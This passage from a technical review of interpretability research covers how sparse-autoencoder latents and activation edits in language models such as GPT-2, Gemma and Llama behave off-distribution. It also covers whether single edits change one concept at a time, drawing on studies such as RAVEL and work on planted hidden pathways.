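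Too little variety in the combinations is also a problem, because *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* requires features to occur together in many different ways before the data can determine a single dictionary. Features that almost always occur together are hard to identify on either account. If an SAE represents two of them with a single latent, setting that latent changes both, and no experiment restricted to that dictionary can reveal that the network has two variables. Yet in toy networks with enough dimensions, correlated features were the ones with nearly perpendicular directions, so the features that are easiest to set independently may be among those an SAE is most likely to mix.

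## How networks respond to combinations that inputs never produce

Field scientists can often study only the combinations that occur naturally. If every wet summer in a region's records was also warm, the records can't show how its forests would grow in a cold, wet one. Interpretability researchers can overwrite a layer with any combination of feature values and record the output. It is harder to know whether that output is evidence about how the network handles ordinary inputs.

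### Why observation leaves the effect open

Suppose two features, A and B, have perpendicular directions, but their strengths, a and b, are equal in every natural activation. On natural inputs, the network's output equals this shared strength. The output could then be b, a, their average, or 5a − 4b. These formulas agree whenever a = b, so no amount of testing on ordinary text can determine which one is right. Raising A alone by 1 would change the output by 0, 1, ½ or 5, respectively.

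The three formulas for arterial plaque had a similar problem, but they gave different results only for patients who could not exist. These four differ on activations that a researcher can build, so raising A alone shows which one is right.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this argument. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations. In the example, V is the line along which A and B change together. Take the true output function F, one observed activation h₀ and any vector ζ perpendicular to V, and define

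F*(h) = F(h) + ζ·(h − h₀)

The added term is zero at every observed activation because h − h₀ lies in V. F and F* therefore produce the same data and the same statistics. But the effect of adding a vector u to the activation differs between them by u·ζ. If u is not in V, a suitable ζ can give the effect any size and either sign.

Data can vary in every direction and still not determine the effect of a combination that never occurs. Suppose features a and b are each 0 or 1 and never both 1. The three observed combinations span the plane, yet the formulas a + b and a + b − 5ab agree on all of them. When both features are 1, the first gives 2 and the second gives −3.

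### How far association misleads in practice

With access to the network, a researcher can compute the gradient of the output and use it to predict what an edit will do. Guo and colleagues call the average prediction the attribution of the edit:

α = E[Δ(h)·∇F(h)]

Here Δ(h) is the vector that the edit adds, and E is the average over prompts. They compared α with the prediction of a linear probe, which regresses the output on a feature's readout. If the output in the first example is b, a probe on A has a slope of 1, although raising A alone doesn't change the output.

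Guo and colleagues ran the comparison on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital and simple arithmetic. For small edits along decoder directions, the median ratio of the measured response to the attribution was between 1.000 and 1.001 in each model. The probe's predictions were typically 130 to 400 times too large. They had picked the latents for their large probe coefficients, which favours overestimates. For latents picked by a feature-importance method, the attribution was still about 3% to 5% of the probe coefficient.

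They also switched latents off one at a time. When this had any effect, the gradient predicted the effect's direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. A prediction of zero counted as wrong, which lowered the probe's score because it read only the last token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect for about 30% to 37% of the selected latents, even though they had a noticeable attribution. Almost none of these latents fired at the last token.

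Features that vary together explain only part of the gap. Guo and colleagues split the gap into exact parts, and another part of similar size arises because the network's response is curved, so the slope across prompts differs from the slope at each prompt. Their groups of comparable prompts were also small, with at most eleven in each. The differences among eleven activations span at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical edit fell outside them, though more prompts would cover more directions.

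The gradient describes the network's response only to small changes from natural activations. For nearly all latents, it still predicted the direction of the effect when the edit was as large as the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the measured response for most latents differed from the prediction by more than half.

### Plateaus around natural activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) tested larger departures by gradually rotating activations from an early layer of GPT-2 in random directions while keeping their length constant. The predicted next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When he started from random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately. Real activations therefore seem to lie on plateaus,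 where small changes have little effect on the output.

Heimersheim's explanation is that networks suppress interference. A real activation might contain about 100 active features out of 20,000. Moving the activation in a random direction adds a little to many inactive features, and if each addition stays below a threshold, later layers filter it out. Interference from superposition has the same form, so a network that computes with superposed features would need such a filter.

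The plateaus fit this hypothesis but do not establish it. Heimersheim warned that they may show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly away from its usual activations. Thresholds could also produce plateaus in a network without superposition. Pushes towards another real activation changed the output sooner than random pushes, which seemed to be more specific evidence. One would expect this difference if pushes towards real activations concentrated the change in fewer features. However, Lee (2024) found that the comparison was flawed because the directions towards real activations also subtracted the original activation. Heimersheim has since become less confident in that result.

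*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes regions where small changes in activations hardly affect the output, except at the boundaries, where the output is highly sensitive. These regions emerge during training and become more defined with further training or in larger models. Tests on newer models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, also show that the size of the push needed to affect the output depends on its direction. Pushes along the difference between two concepts, such as English and Mandarin, have a strong effect at much smaller sizes than pushes along SAE directions or random ones.

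If plateaus are common, many of the small shifts that an edit causes in other features are harmless. But a small edit may have almost no effect because the activation stayed on the plateau, so this result does not show that the edited feature is unimportant.

### Activations assembled from latents

A researcher can choose any set of latents from a dictionary and add up their directions. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested whether GPT-2 responds to such sums as it does to real activations. They encoded a real activation with an SAE, replaced its active latents with others at the same strengths, and decoded the result. In one version, they chose the new latents at random. In a second, each new latent fired about as often as the one it replaced. The third also matched how much each latent's direction overlapped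 with that of the strongest latent.

They then moved from a real activation towards each synthetic one in 100 steps and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest. The difference scores in the table compare the distribution of these steps with the distribution for real targets. A score of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

| Target | Average step of fastest change | Difference with steps of fixed length | Difference with steps scaled to the distance |
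|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random point with matching mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched for frequency and overlap | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With steps of fixed length, matching the overlaps made synthetic activations behave much more like real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents". But much of the improvement from matching arises because the matched activations lie closer to the starting point. When step length scales with that distance, activations built from random latents score slightly better than either matched version.

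A second test supports the conclusion better. Giglemiani and colleagues moved each kind of activation in random directions. Plateaus were widest around real activations. They were about as narrow around activations matched for overlap as around random points, and narrowest around activations matched only for frequency. SAE reconstruction errors explained little of the difference.

A researcher can therefore combine familiar dictionary latents at familiar strengths and still get an unusual response from the network. This evidence covers only one layer of one small model from 2019. The method for building the synthetic activations also didn't account for which latents normally occur together, so a better one might produce wider plateaus.

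### Harmless and harmful departures

Ordinary editing methods also produce unnatural activations. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They also prove that swapping coordinates eventually leaves the natural set for any shape except a box aligned with the axes, where inputs already produce every combination of coordinate values.

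They found the same kind of departure from natural activations with three common methods in language models. One adds the difference between the average activations of two groups. Another replaces activations with SAE reconstructions, which causes a departure even if nobody edits a latent. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a direction such that swapping values along it between two inputs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

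Some departures from the activations that inputs produce don't affect the output. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the product. An unnatural combination can also be harmless if later layers use only part of its information. Suppose the output depends on one variable only through its sign, and that variable is usually large when a second variable is large. Reducing the first variable to a small positive value while the second stays large may create a combination that never occurs, but the output stays the same because the first variable is still positive.

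Harmful departures recruit what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs. Their worked example has four activation entries and three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "class A" if the three units add up to more than zero. The natural activations of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which switches on u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which switches on u₂. The natural activations of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), leave all three units off, so no natural activation switches on u₃.

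To change the network's answer from B to A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Now u₁ and u₂ are zero and u₃ is 0.5, so the network answers A. But this answer comes entirely from u₃, which no natural input activates, and not from the mechanism that normally produces it.

The same edit can have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. At a context value of 0.7, the edited activation still gives A. At 0.8 it gives C, although no natural activation in the example gives C at that value. A researcher who tested the edit only at 0.7 would miss this.

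Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. The example supports the claim that adding this vector to this B activation produces the answer A, but not that the network normally recognises A by the same route.

### Planted pathways

In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which edits succeed through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases with a known answer by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit had a threshold slightly above the highest value that any of their test prompts produced, so none of the prompts activated it. They then edited activations to change a verb from singular to plural or a pronoun from "he" to "she", or the reverse. If an edit stopped working when they switched the planted units off, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

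Liu and Chen tested how well two common measures of an edited activation's distance from natural ones separate wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. A perfect measure scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. For pronouns, the scores were between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. For verbs, no score exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one.

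Their alternative reruns the edit while keeping each neuron in the later layers within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their natural ranges.

A fourth kind of pathway is more relevant to independent settability. It spread its effect over 128 existing neurons and kept each within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural. On the three larger models, the range test scored between 0.39 and 0.70, so checking each neuron separately can miss an unnatural combination. A version of the test that first moved the later activations towards nearby natural ones scored 0.73 to 0.85 in the Pythia models and for verbs in Qwen, but for pronouns it scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

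Methods that search for an effective edit are especially likely to find hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the first three kinds, 81% to 100% of its successes on pronouns relied mainly on those pathways. For the fourth kind, the share was 6% to 25%. In GPT-2, a training penalty on unnatural later activations reduced the share for the first three kinds from nearly all successes to under 5%.

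Planted pathways show what a test can miss but not how common hidden pathways are in ordinary networks, so Liu and Chen also ran the range test on the unmodified models. With standard edits, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The exception was Qwen when they barred DAS from the main directions that carry the relevant information. About 30% of its successes on verbs then depended heavily on such neurons (49 of 154 under one setting and 47 of 155 under another).

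The low figures for standard edits are reassuring about individual neurons, but not about combinations of their values. In the models with planted pathways, the same test flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds and at most 2.6% for the fourth. If standard edits often relied on unnatural combinations of ordinary values, this test would rarely detect it.

### Whether a prompt could produce the same activation

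If some unusual prompt produced the edited activation, the network's response to it would be part of its normal behaviour. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces the activations that result from steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activation at every token.

Prompts are strings of discrete tokens, so one can list all of them and the activations they produce, whereas the space of possible activations is continuous. An activation moved by a random vector therefore has zero probability of exactly matching one that a prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues extend this result to vectors computed from the model as the difference between two groups' average activations. A researcher could choose a vector that makes one steered activation match a natural one, but the two sequences would then almost surely differ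 at the next token. The proofs assume smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic.

The paper also reports a search for matching prompts in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. The tokens with the closest activations usually spelled out the original prompt, even when the steering was strong. The search covers only prompts of the same length as the original, so the claim about all prompts depends on the theorem.

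Exact reachability is a very demanding standard, because changing a natural activation in its tenth decimal place almost surely makes it unreachable too, even though the output would be practically the same. Mishra and colleagues do not determine how close steered activations come to natural ones.

Finite precision also weakens the argument. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, under which different texts almost surely produce different activations. With 16-bit entries, Gemma 2 2B has fewer possible activations at a position than there are texts of more than about 2,050 tokens, so some texts must share one. However, the search also failed in a model that Mishra and colleagues had rounded to 4 bits.

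Since nearly every edit produces an unreachable activation, unreachability can't distinguish edits that mislead from edits that don't.

### What an unnatural edit can show

Some researchers conclude that off-distribution edits mislead about the mechanism. Others value them because natural inputs hide causal structure. Both can be right about the same network. Return to features A and B, which always have equal strength, and suppose the output is

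b + 10·ReLU(a − b − ½)

On natural inputs the second term is always zero. Starting with both features at 1, raising A to 1.2 leaves the output at 1, which correctly shows that the output normally depends on B alone. No natural input could have shown this. Raising A to 2 increases the output to 6 by activating a unit that is otherwise inactive. A researcher who made only the larger edit would conclude that A has a strong effect on the output, which is true of the function the later layers compute but not of how they process ordinary inputs.

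Small edits alone can miss real mechanisms, though. Suppose the output is a + b, capped at 1, and natural inputs switch the two features either both fully on or both fully off. When both are on, a small change to either has no effect, and the gradient is zero. A researcher has to switch one feature off completely to learn that the other is enough to keep the output at 1. This combination never occurs naturally, but it reveals a real backup that works through the same sum and cap as the normal response. The voltage clamp was informative in a similar way, because it maintained combinations of voltage and current that an unclamped nerve would not.

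So an edit is better judged by whether its effect passes through units that play the same role on natural inputs, since neither its size nor its distance from natural activations determines whether it misleads. Researchers can partly check this by trying edits of several sizes in several contexts and by testing whether the effect survives when later neurons stay within their natural ranges. Hidden pathways are a good reason to run these checks, but there is little evidence so far that they are common enough to justify giving up unnatural edits, which are often the only way to separate features that always occur together. No available check is reliable for combinations in which every neuron has an ordinary value, so the low rates measured in unmodified models don't establish how often such edits mislead.

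## Whether concepts can be changed one at a time through their features

Changing one feature can affect several aspects of a network's behaviour, even if every other feature in the layer stays the same. Similarly, a person can set hot and cold taps separately, but each tap changes both the flow and the temperature of the water. To make the water hotter without changing the flow, they have to open the hot tap and close the cold one by the same amount.

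Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, so an experimenter can give them any pair of values, f₁ and f₂. Later layers use them to compute scores for two concepts:

y₁ = f₁ + 0.5f₂
y₂ = 0.5f₁ + f₂

Raising f₁ by 1 raises the first score by 1 and the second by 0.5. Within the layer, this edit changes only f₁, but it is only partly selective, where selectivity is the degree to which an edit aimed at one concept leaves the network's treatment of other concepts unchanged. The experimenter can still change the first score alone by raising f₁ by 4/3 and lowering f₂ by 2/3, because the two features can be set separately.

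Features can therefore meet Woodward's condition even if none of them controls just one concept. Finding that an edit to a single feature changes several concepts does not by itself show whether the features can be set independently.

### Latents that track single concepts

Testing selectivity requires texts in which the researcher knows the value of every concept being studied. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated such texts from a grammar whose rules were chosen at random. They made 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and labelled each for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also set the correlation between the science domain and positive sentiment in the training data anywhere from 0 to 1 by including more sentences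 with both.

They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations, without changing the language models. ReLU SAEs are the simple kind described at the start of this report. Their Top-K SAEs keep the 128 largest latents for each activation. SpADE SAEs make weaker assumptions about the shapes that concepts form in activation space. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) are trained on the differences between the activations of two sentences. They compared these with linear probes, which learn from the labels, and with public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

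Their first measure was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept value, such as past tense, they found the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with it in the training data. They then measured that latent's correlation with the value on test sentences in which the concepts varied independently, and averaged over concepts. An MCC of 1 would mean that every value has a latent that tracks it perfectly. Probes scored best until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs were usually the best of the methods that learn without labels, and the public SAEs did about as well.

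A second set of measures, called DCI-ES, helps explain why the SAEs fell short of a perfect MCC. Classifiers learn to predict each concept from the latents, which shows how important each latent is for each concept. If p is the list of shares in which one latent's importance is divided among the concepts, its disentanglement is

D = 1 − H(p)

where H is the entropy, scaled so that an even split gives 1. A latent that helps to predict only one concept has a disentanglement of 1, and one that is equally useful for all of them has a disentanglement of 0. Completeness applies the same formula to the way a concept's importance is divided among latents, so it is 1 when one latent does all the work. Informativeness measures how accurately a classifier can recover the concepts, and explicitness measures how simple that classifier can be.

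All the SAEs had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low completeness. Most latents were useful for predicting only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. When Mueller and colleagues limited how many latents a probe could use, its performance generally levelled off at about ten. They therefore expected edits to be selective. If steering failed, they thought it would be because a single latent had too little effect on its own concept.

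### Steering one concept at a time

For each concept value, they clamped the best-correlated latent to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back, as Templeton and colleagues did, so that the error could not account for any change. They then used probes at the model's last layer to estimate how much the edit changed the log-odds of every concept value (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the value is present to the probability that it is absent).

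The selectivity score of a latent is

|effect on its own concept value| / Σ |effects on the values of other concepts|

For example, when the target is positive sentiment, the sum covers voices, tenses and domains but leaves out neutral and negative sentiment, because those should change. A second score, concept independence, has the same numerator but divides it by the effects that the latents chosen for other concepts have on this one. It is unrelated to statistical independence or Woodward's condition. Neither score has an upper limit. A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect.

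The table gives the average scores, for SAEs trained on data in which science and positive sentiment had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9.

| Type of SAE | Correlation | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
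| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Steering raised the log-odds of the intended concept, but it also changed those of other concepts. At a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. If they are spread across eight other values, the average side effect is about 43% as large as the intended effect. The most selective latent in any of these SAEs scored 1.29, so even its side effects added up to 78% of the intended effect. The score depends on how many other values the researcher includes, since each additional value can only increase the sum of the side effects.

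Stronger correlations in the SAE's training data did not consistently make edits less selective. Edits were more selective at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons. The language models had not been trained on the correlated sentences, so this result is weak evidence about what happens when a network learns from correlated concepts.

The choice of latents could have explained the failures, since other researchers have found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with latents chosen by gradient for their influence on the probes. The effects became much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower. Choosing latents for their influence on one concept does not exclude those that also influence others.

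The correlational scores did not predict any of this because they measure how latents respond to sentences. A latent can fire only for scientific sentences, yet adding its decoder direction may affect the scores for tense and sentiment too.

Linear probes at the middle layer recognised the values of their own concepts almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the values of other concepts, so the information about the four concepts was separately available in the activations. An experimenter could presumably change one probe's output without changing the others. But this would show only that the concepts can be separated in the middle layer, and later layers may not use the probes' directions to extract this information.

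### Steering two latents at once

Mueller and colleagues next tested whether the effects of two edits add up. They call two features disjoint if they affect subspaces that do not overlap and their effects do not interact. In practice they tested the following equation, where E is the change in a concept's log-odds:

E(both latents) = E(first latent alone) + E(second latent alone)

When the latent for science or for positive sentiment was steered together with an unrelated latent, the sum of their separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly. The steering sizes ranged from 0.1 to 5 times the latents' highest activations, and R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE type, model and correlation in the comparison.

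These results are consistent with the low selectivity. In the example with y₁ and y₂, each feature changes both scores, but the effects of the two features add up exactly. When effects are additive, a researcher who knows what two edits do separately can predict what they do together, even if each edit changes more than one concept.

Selective edits also need not be additive. Suppose one concept's score is f₁ + f₁f₂, and both features start at zero. Raising f₂ alone doesn't change this score, so f₂ would appear perfectly selective with respect to this concept in a test of single edits. But raising f₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score when f₂ is 0 and 2 when f₂ is 1. Researchers therefore need to test selectivity and additivity separately.

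Additivity is also weak evidence that two features occupy separate subspaces, even though Mueller and colleagues include this in their definition. If the output is a linear function of the activation, with gradient g, then adding vectors u and v changes it by

g·(u + v) = g·u + g·v

This holds however much u and v overlap, so even two edits along almost the same direction would pass the test. An R² near 1 does show that the later layers respond to the two edits with little interaction.

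The SSAE results are weaker evidence for that conclusion. Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the last layer, where the probes also read the concepts, so little or no computation separates the edit from the measurement. In that case, the effects on a linear probe's scores add up whatever the latents are like. The results for ReLU and Top-K SAEs are more informative because those edits pass through half the network. R² can also be high despite small interactions when the effects vary widely, as they should when edit sizes differ by a factor of 50.

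If effects were nearly additive, a researcher could measure each latent's effect on each concept, put the results in a matrix, and solve for a combination of edits that changes one concept and cancels the side effects on the others, as in the example with 4/3 and −2/3. This is like compensating for overlap within a layer, except that it cancels effects on the output instead of shifts in readouts. It requires at least as many latents with sufficiently different effects as there are concepts to control, and it cancels side effects only on the concepts that the researcher measured.

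### Changing one fact about a city

The concepts in the generated sentences were unrelated by design. Facts about real things are often connected, so edits to them are harder to judge. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built from five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each kind has at least four attributes. The attributes of the 3,552 cities are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

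Suppose a researcher believes that a set of latents represents which continent a city is in. To test this, the researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the values of those latents with their values from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". The researcher then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the model should still answer "French". Taking the values from a real sentence keeps each edited feature within its natural range, though it may still create a combination of values that no input produces.

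The Cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute changes to the right new value. The Iso score is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two:

Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso)

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Meta's open model Llama 2 7B. The table shows their results in per cent, both for cities and other entities that were new to the method and for familiar entities in new phrasings. DAS, the direction-learning method from the previous section, learns only to change the targeted attribute, while multi-task DAS also learns to leave other attributes unchanged.

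| Method | New entities | New phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE with 16,384 latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that did nothing would score about 50. Its Cause score would be 0, and its Iso score would be close to 100 because the benchmark generally keeps only questions that the model answers correctly before the edit. The SAE scored slightly lower than this, possibly in part because its edits replaced the activation with a reconstruction and did not add the reconstruction error back. This could spoil answers even when the chosen latents were correct. The other methods in the table do not have this problem.

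These figures are for an early SAE. Among the newer SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on RAVEL, those with less overlap did no better, which suggests that overlap is not the main obstacle to changing one attribute at a time.

When Huang and colleagues let a method edit more dimensions, its Cause score usually rose and its Iso score fell. The targeted attribute changed more reliably, but the attributes that were supposed to stay the same also changed more often. Attributes were better separated in deeper layers. For the country of a city, the Iso score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

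Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude, remained hard to separate even when the methods were trained to separate them. All five methods that learned from labels or edits did poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in the model rather than in any one method. Language and continent, by contrast, could be separated.

It is not always clear that a model should keep the other attributes fixed. A city's country determines its continent, except in the few countries that span two. A perfect RAVEL score requires the model to place Paris in Japan and still say that it is in Europe. If the model infers the continent from the country, changing the country should also change the continent, but RAVEL counts this correct inference as a failure. The same could be true of country and language, though the link is weaker.

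This explanation doesn't work for latitude and longitude, since knowing one gives very little information about the other. Huang and colleagues point out that both are numbers in the same format. Perhaps the model uses some of the same mechanisms to produce both, or the methods find directions for "coordinates" in general. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

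### Editing names in a sentence

A dictionary is easier to assess on a task for which researchers already know what information the network uses. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behavior to groups of attention heads, which move information between words. The heads track three attributes: the name that appears once (Mary), the name that appears twice (John), and which of the two comes first.

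In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a dictionary by averaging activations over prompts with known attributes. The vector for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where the single name is Mary, minus the average over all prompts. Each activation should then be roughly the overall average plus one vector for each of the three attributes. To change Mary to Alice, the researcher subtracts the Mary vector from the activation and adds the Alice vector.

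This task has an advantage over RAVEL because almost every combination of the three attributes has an ordinary prompt. Makelov and colleagues could therefore compare each edit with the correct result. They obtained that result by running the model on the prompt with the new name and copying over its activation. Edit accuracy is the share of edits that lead to the same next word as this replacement. They also used probes to check that each edit changed the intended attribute and preserved the other two, and the supervised dictionary did well on both counts.

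An SAE has no latent labelled "Mary", so an algorithm searched for the latents to remove and add that would bring the activation closest to the correct one. In the main comparison, it removed one latent and added one, as the supervised dictionary does. In a stricter version, it could use only latents whose firing matched the old and new names.

High accuracy isn't enough to show that such an edit is selective. An SAE could have a separate latent for every combination of the two names and their order, which would take about 100,000 latents. Each prompt would then activate just one latent, and swapping it for another would replace all three attributes at once. The edit would get the right answer every time without separating anything. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the activation an edit removes. If the reconstruction without its constant term is r = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, the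 weight of latent i is

aᵢwᵢ·r / ‖r‖²

The weights add up to 1, so an edit that removes a latent with a weight close to 1 overwrites nearly everything. A good edit combines high accuracy with a small weight.

Simple ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary by this standard. Top-K SAEs with three active latents came close to it, especially when the algorithm could choose latents freely. Gated SAEs, a third type, also came close, though to a lesser extent. Allowing the simple SAEs to change more latents helped only a little. SAEs with random decoder directions kept fixed during training did much worse, so the trained latents had learned something useful about the task.

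All these comparisons used the same network, attributes and intervention sites. Changing only the dictionary turned poor control into good control. A researcher who had tried only the simple SAEs might have wrongly concluded that GPT-2 doesn't represent the names separately.

However, the task was easier for the best SAEs than for most SAEs, because Makelov and colleagues trained them on activations from this one kind of sentence, in which little varies apart from the three attributes. Simple SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than simple SAEs trained on the task. Separating three attributes in a template is also far easier than separating the thousands of features in a large dictionary.

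### The same latent in different contexts

All these scores are averages over many sentences, so they could hide latents whose effects differ between contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the effects vary for three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents.

They removed one latent at a time wherever it was active and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. As a baseline they used the SAE's reconstruction with the latent still in place, so that reconstruction error would not distort the comparison. Within the layer, removing a latent always subtracts the same direction, and only the amount varies. If the later layers treated it the same way every time, the changes in the scores would also point in one direction. The simplest test takes the cosine between the changes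 in every pair of contexts and averages them:

C = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ cos(Δₐ, Δ_b)

where n is the number of contexts and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different contexts a and b. C is 1 if the effect always has the same direction. If C was low, they looked for other patterns, such as effects that fall into a few groups or lie in a space with only a few dimensions.

Hoang and colleagues distinguish latents with a "value-like" role, which are tied to a fixed piece of information such as Paris, from latents with a "pointer-like" role, which take part in an operation such as copying whatever word followed the current one last time. For the value-like role, they used latents that a RAVEL method had selected for editing a city's country. For the pointer-like role, they used latents that were active almost all the time in tasks like copying random words, following made-up rules and translating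 from examples.

Of the value-like latents, 10,632 were active in enough contexts to analyse, and only 25 of these had effects in one consistent direction. Some other simple structure appeared in 14% of the latents for the ReLU SAE, 36% for the Top-K SAE and 30% for the Matryoshka SAE. The rest had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns. Of the 239 pointer-like latents, which include repeats across tasks, three had effects in one consistent direction and three more had effects confined to a few dimensions.

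The model still depended on the pointer-like latents. On a task that required matching trigger words to labels, removing nine of these latents from the Top-K SAE together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents that were about equally active left it at 93.6% on average. This experiment also edited several latents at once, but it tested whether the group was necessary, not whether the effects of its members add up.

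The effects of pointer-like latents should vary between prompts. A latent that helps to copy a word, for example, should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, though its effect on copying may be the same each time. Whether an effect counts as consistent therefore depends on how the researcher describes the output. Dong similarly argued that an intervention may be well-defined for one effect and ambiguous for another.

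The small number of consistent value-like latents is more surprising, but it may partly reflect how Hoang and colleagues chose the latents. For a single attribute, the RAVEL method selected 12,900 latents from the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of these probably have little to do with countries. The categories also depend on thresholds, and the study covers one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per latent.

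Effects that vary with context are a form of interaction, since the context consists of the values of other features. They don't necessarily contradict the nearly perfect additivity that Mueller and colleagues found. That experiment steered pairs of latents in simple generated sentences and measured a handful of concept scores, while the other removed latents in much more varied prompts and measured effects across the whole vocabulary. Additivity for the few pairs in the first experiment doesn't imply that a latent has the same effect everywhere.

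Variables can also interact and still meet Woodward's condition. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, but one can strike the match and remove the oxygen independently. If features in a network interact, a selectivity score measured on one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

### Why an edit may fail to be selective

Suppose a researcher clamps a latent for scientific text and the model also becomes more likely to use the passive voice. At least four explanations are possible, and they have different implications for whether the two features can be set separately.

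First, the directions for science and the passive voice may overlap, so editing the science direction shifts both readouts. Second, if the SAE's training data contained many scientific sentences in the passive, its science latent may combine two directions that are separate in the network. Third, the network may have learned that scientific writing often uses the passive, so making the text scientific also makes the passive more likely. Fourth, the edit may be so large that it activates parts of the network that scientific text never would.

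Only overlap between feature directions bears directly on independent settability. Even then, if the directions are linearly independent, a compensated edit may be able to set the features separately. If the dictionary is wrong, the network's own features could still be independent. A causal link between features doesn't count against independent settability, since changing a cause should change its effects.

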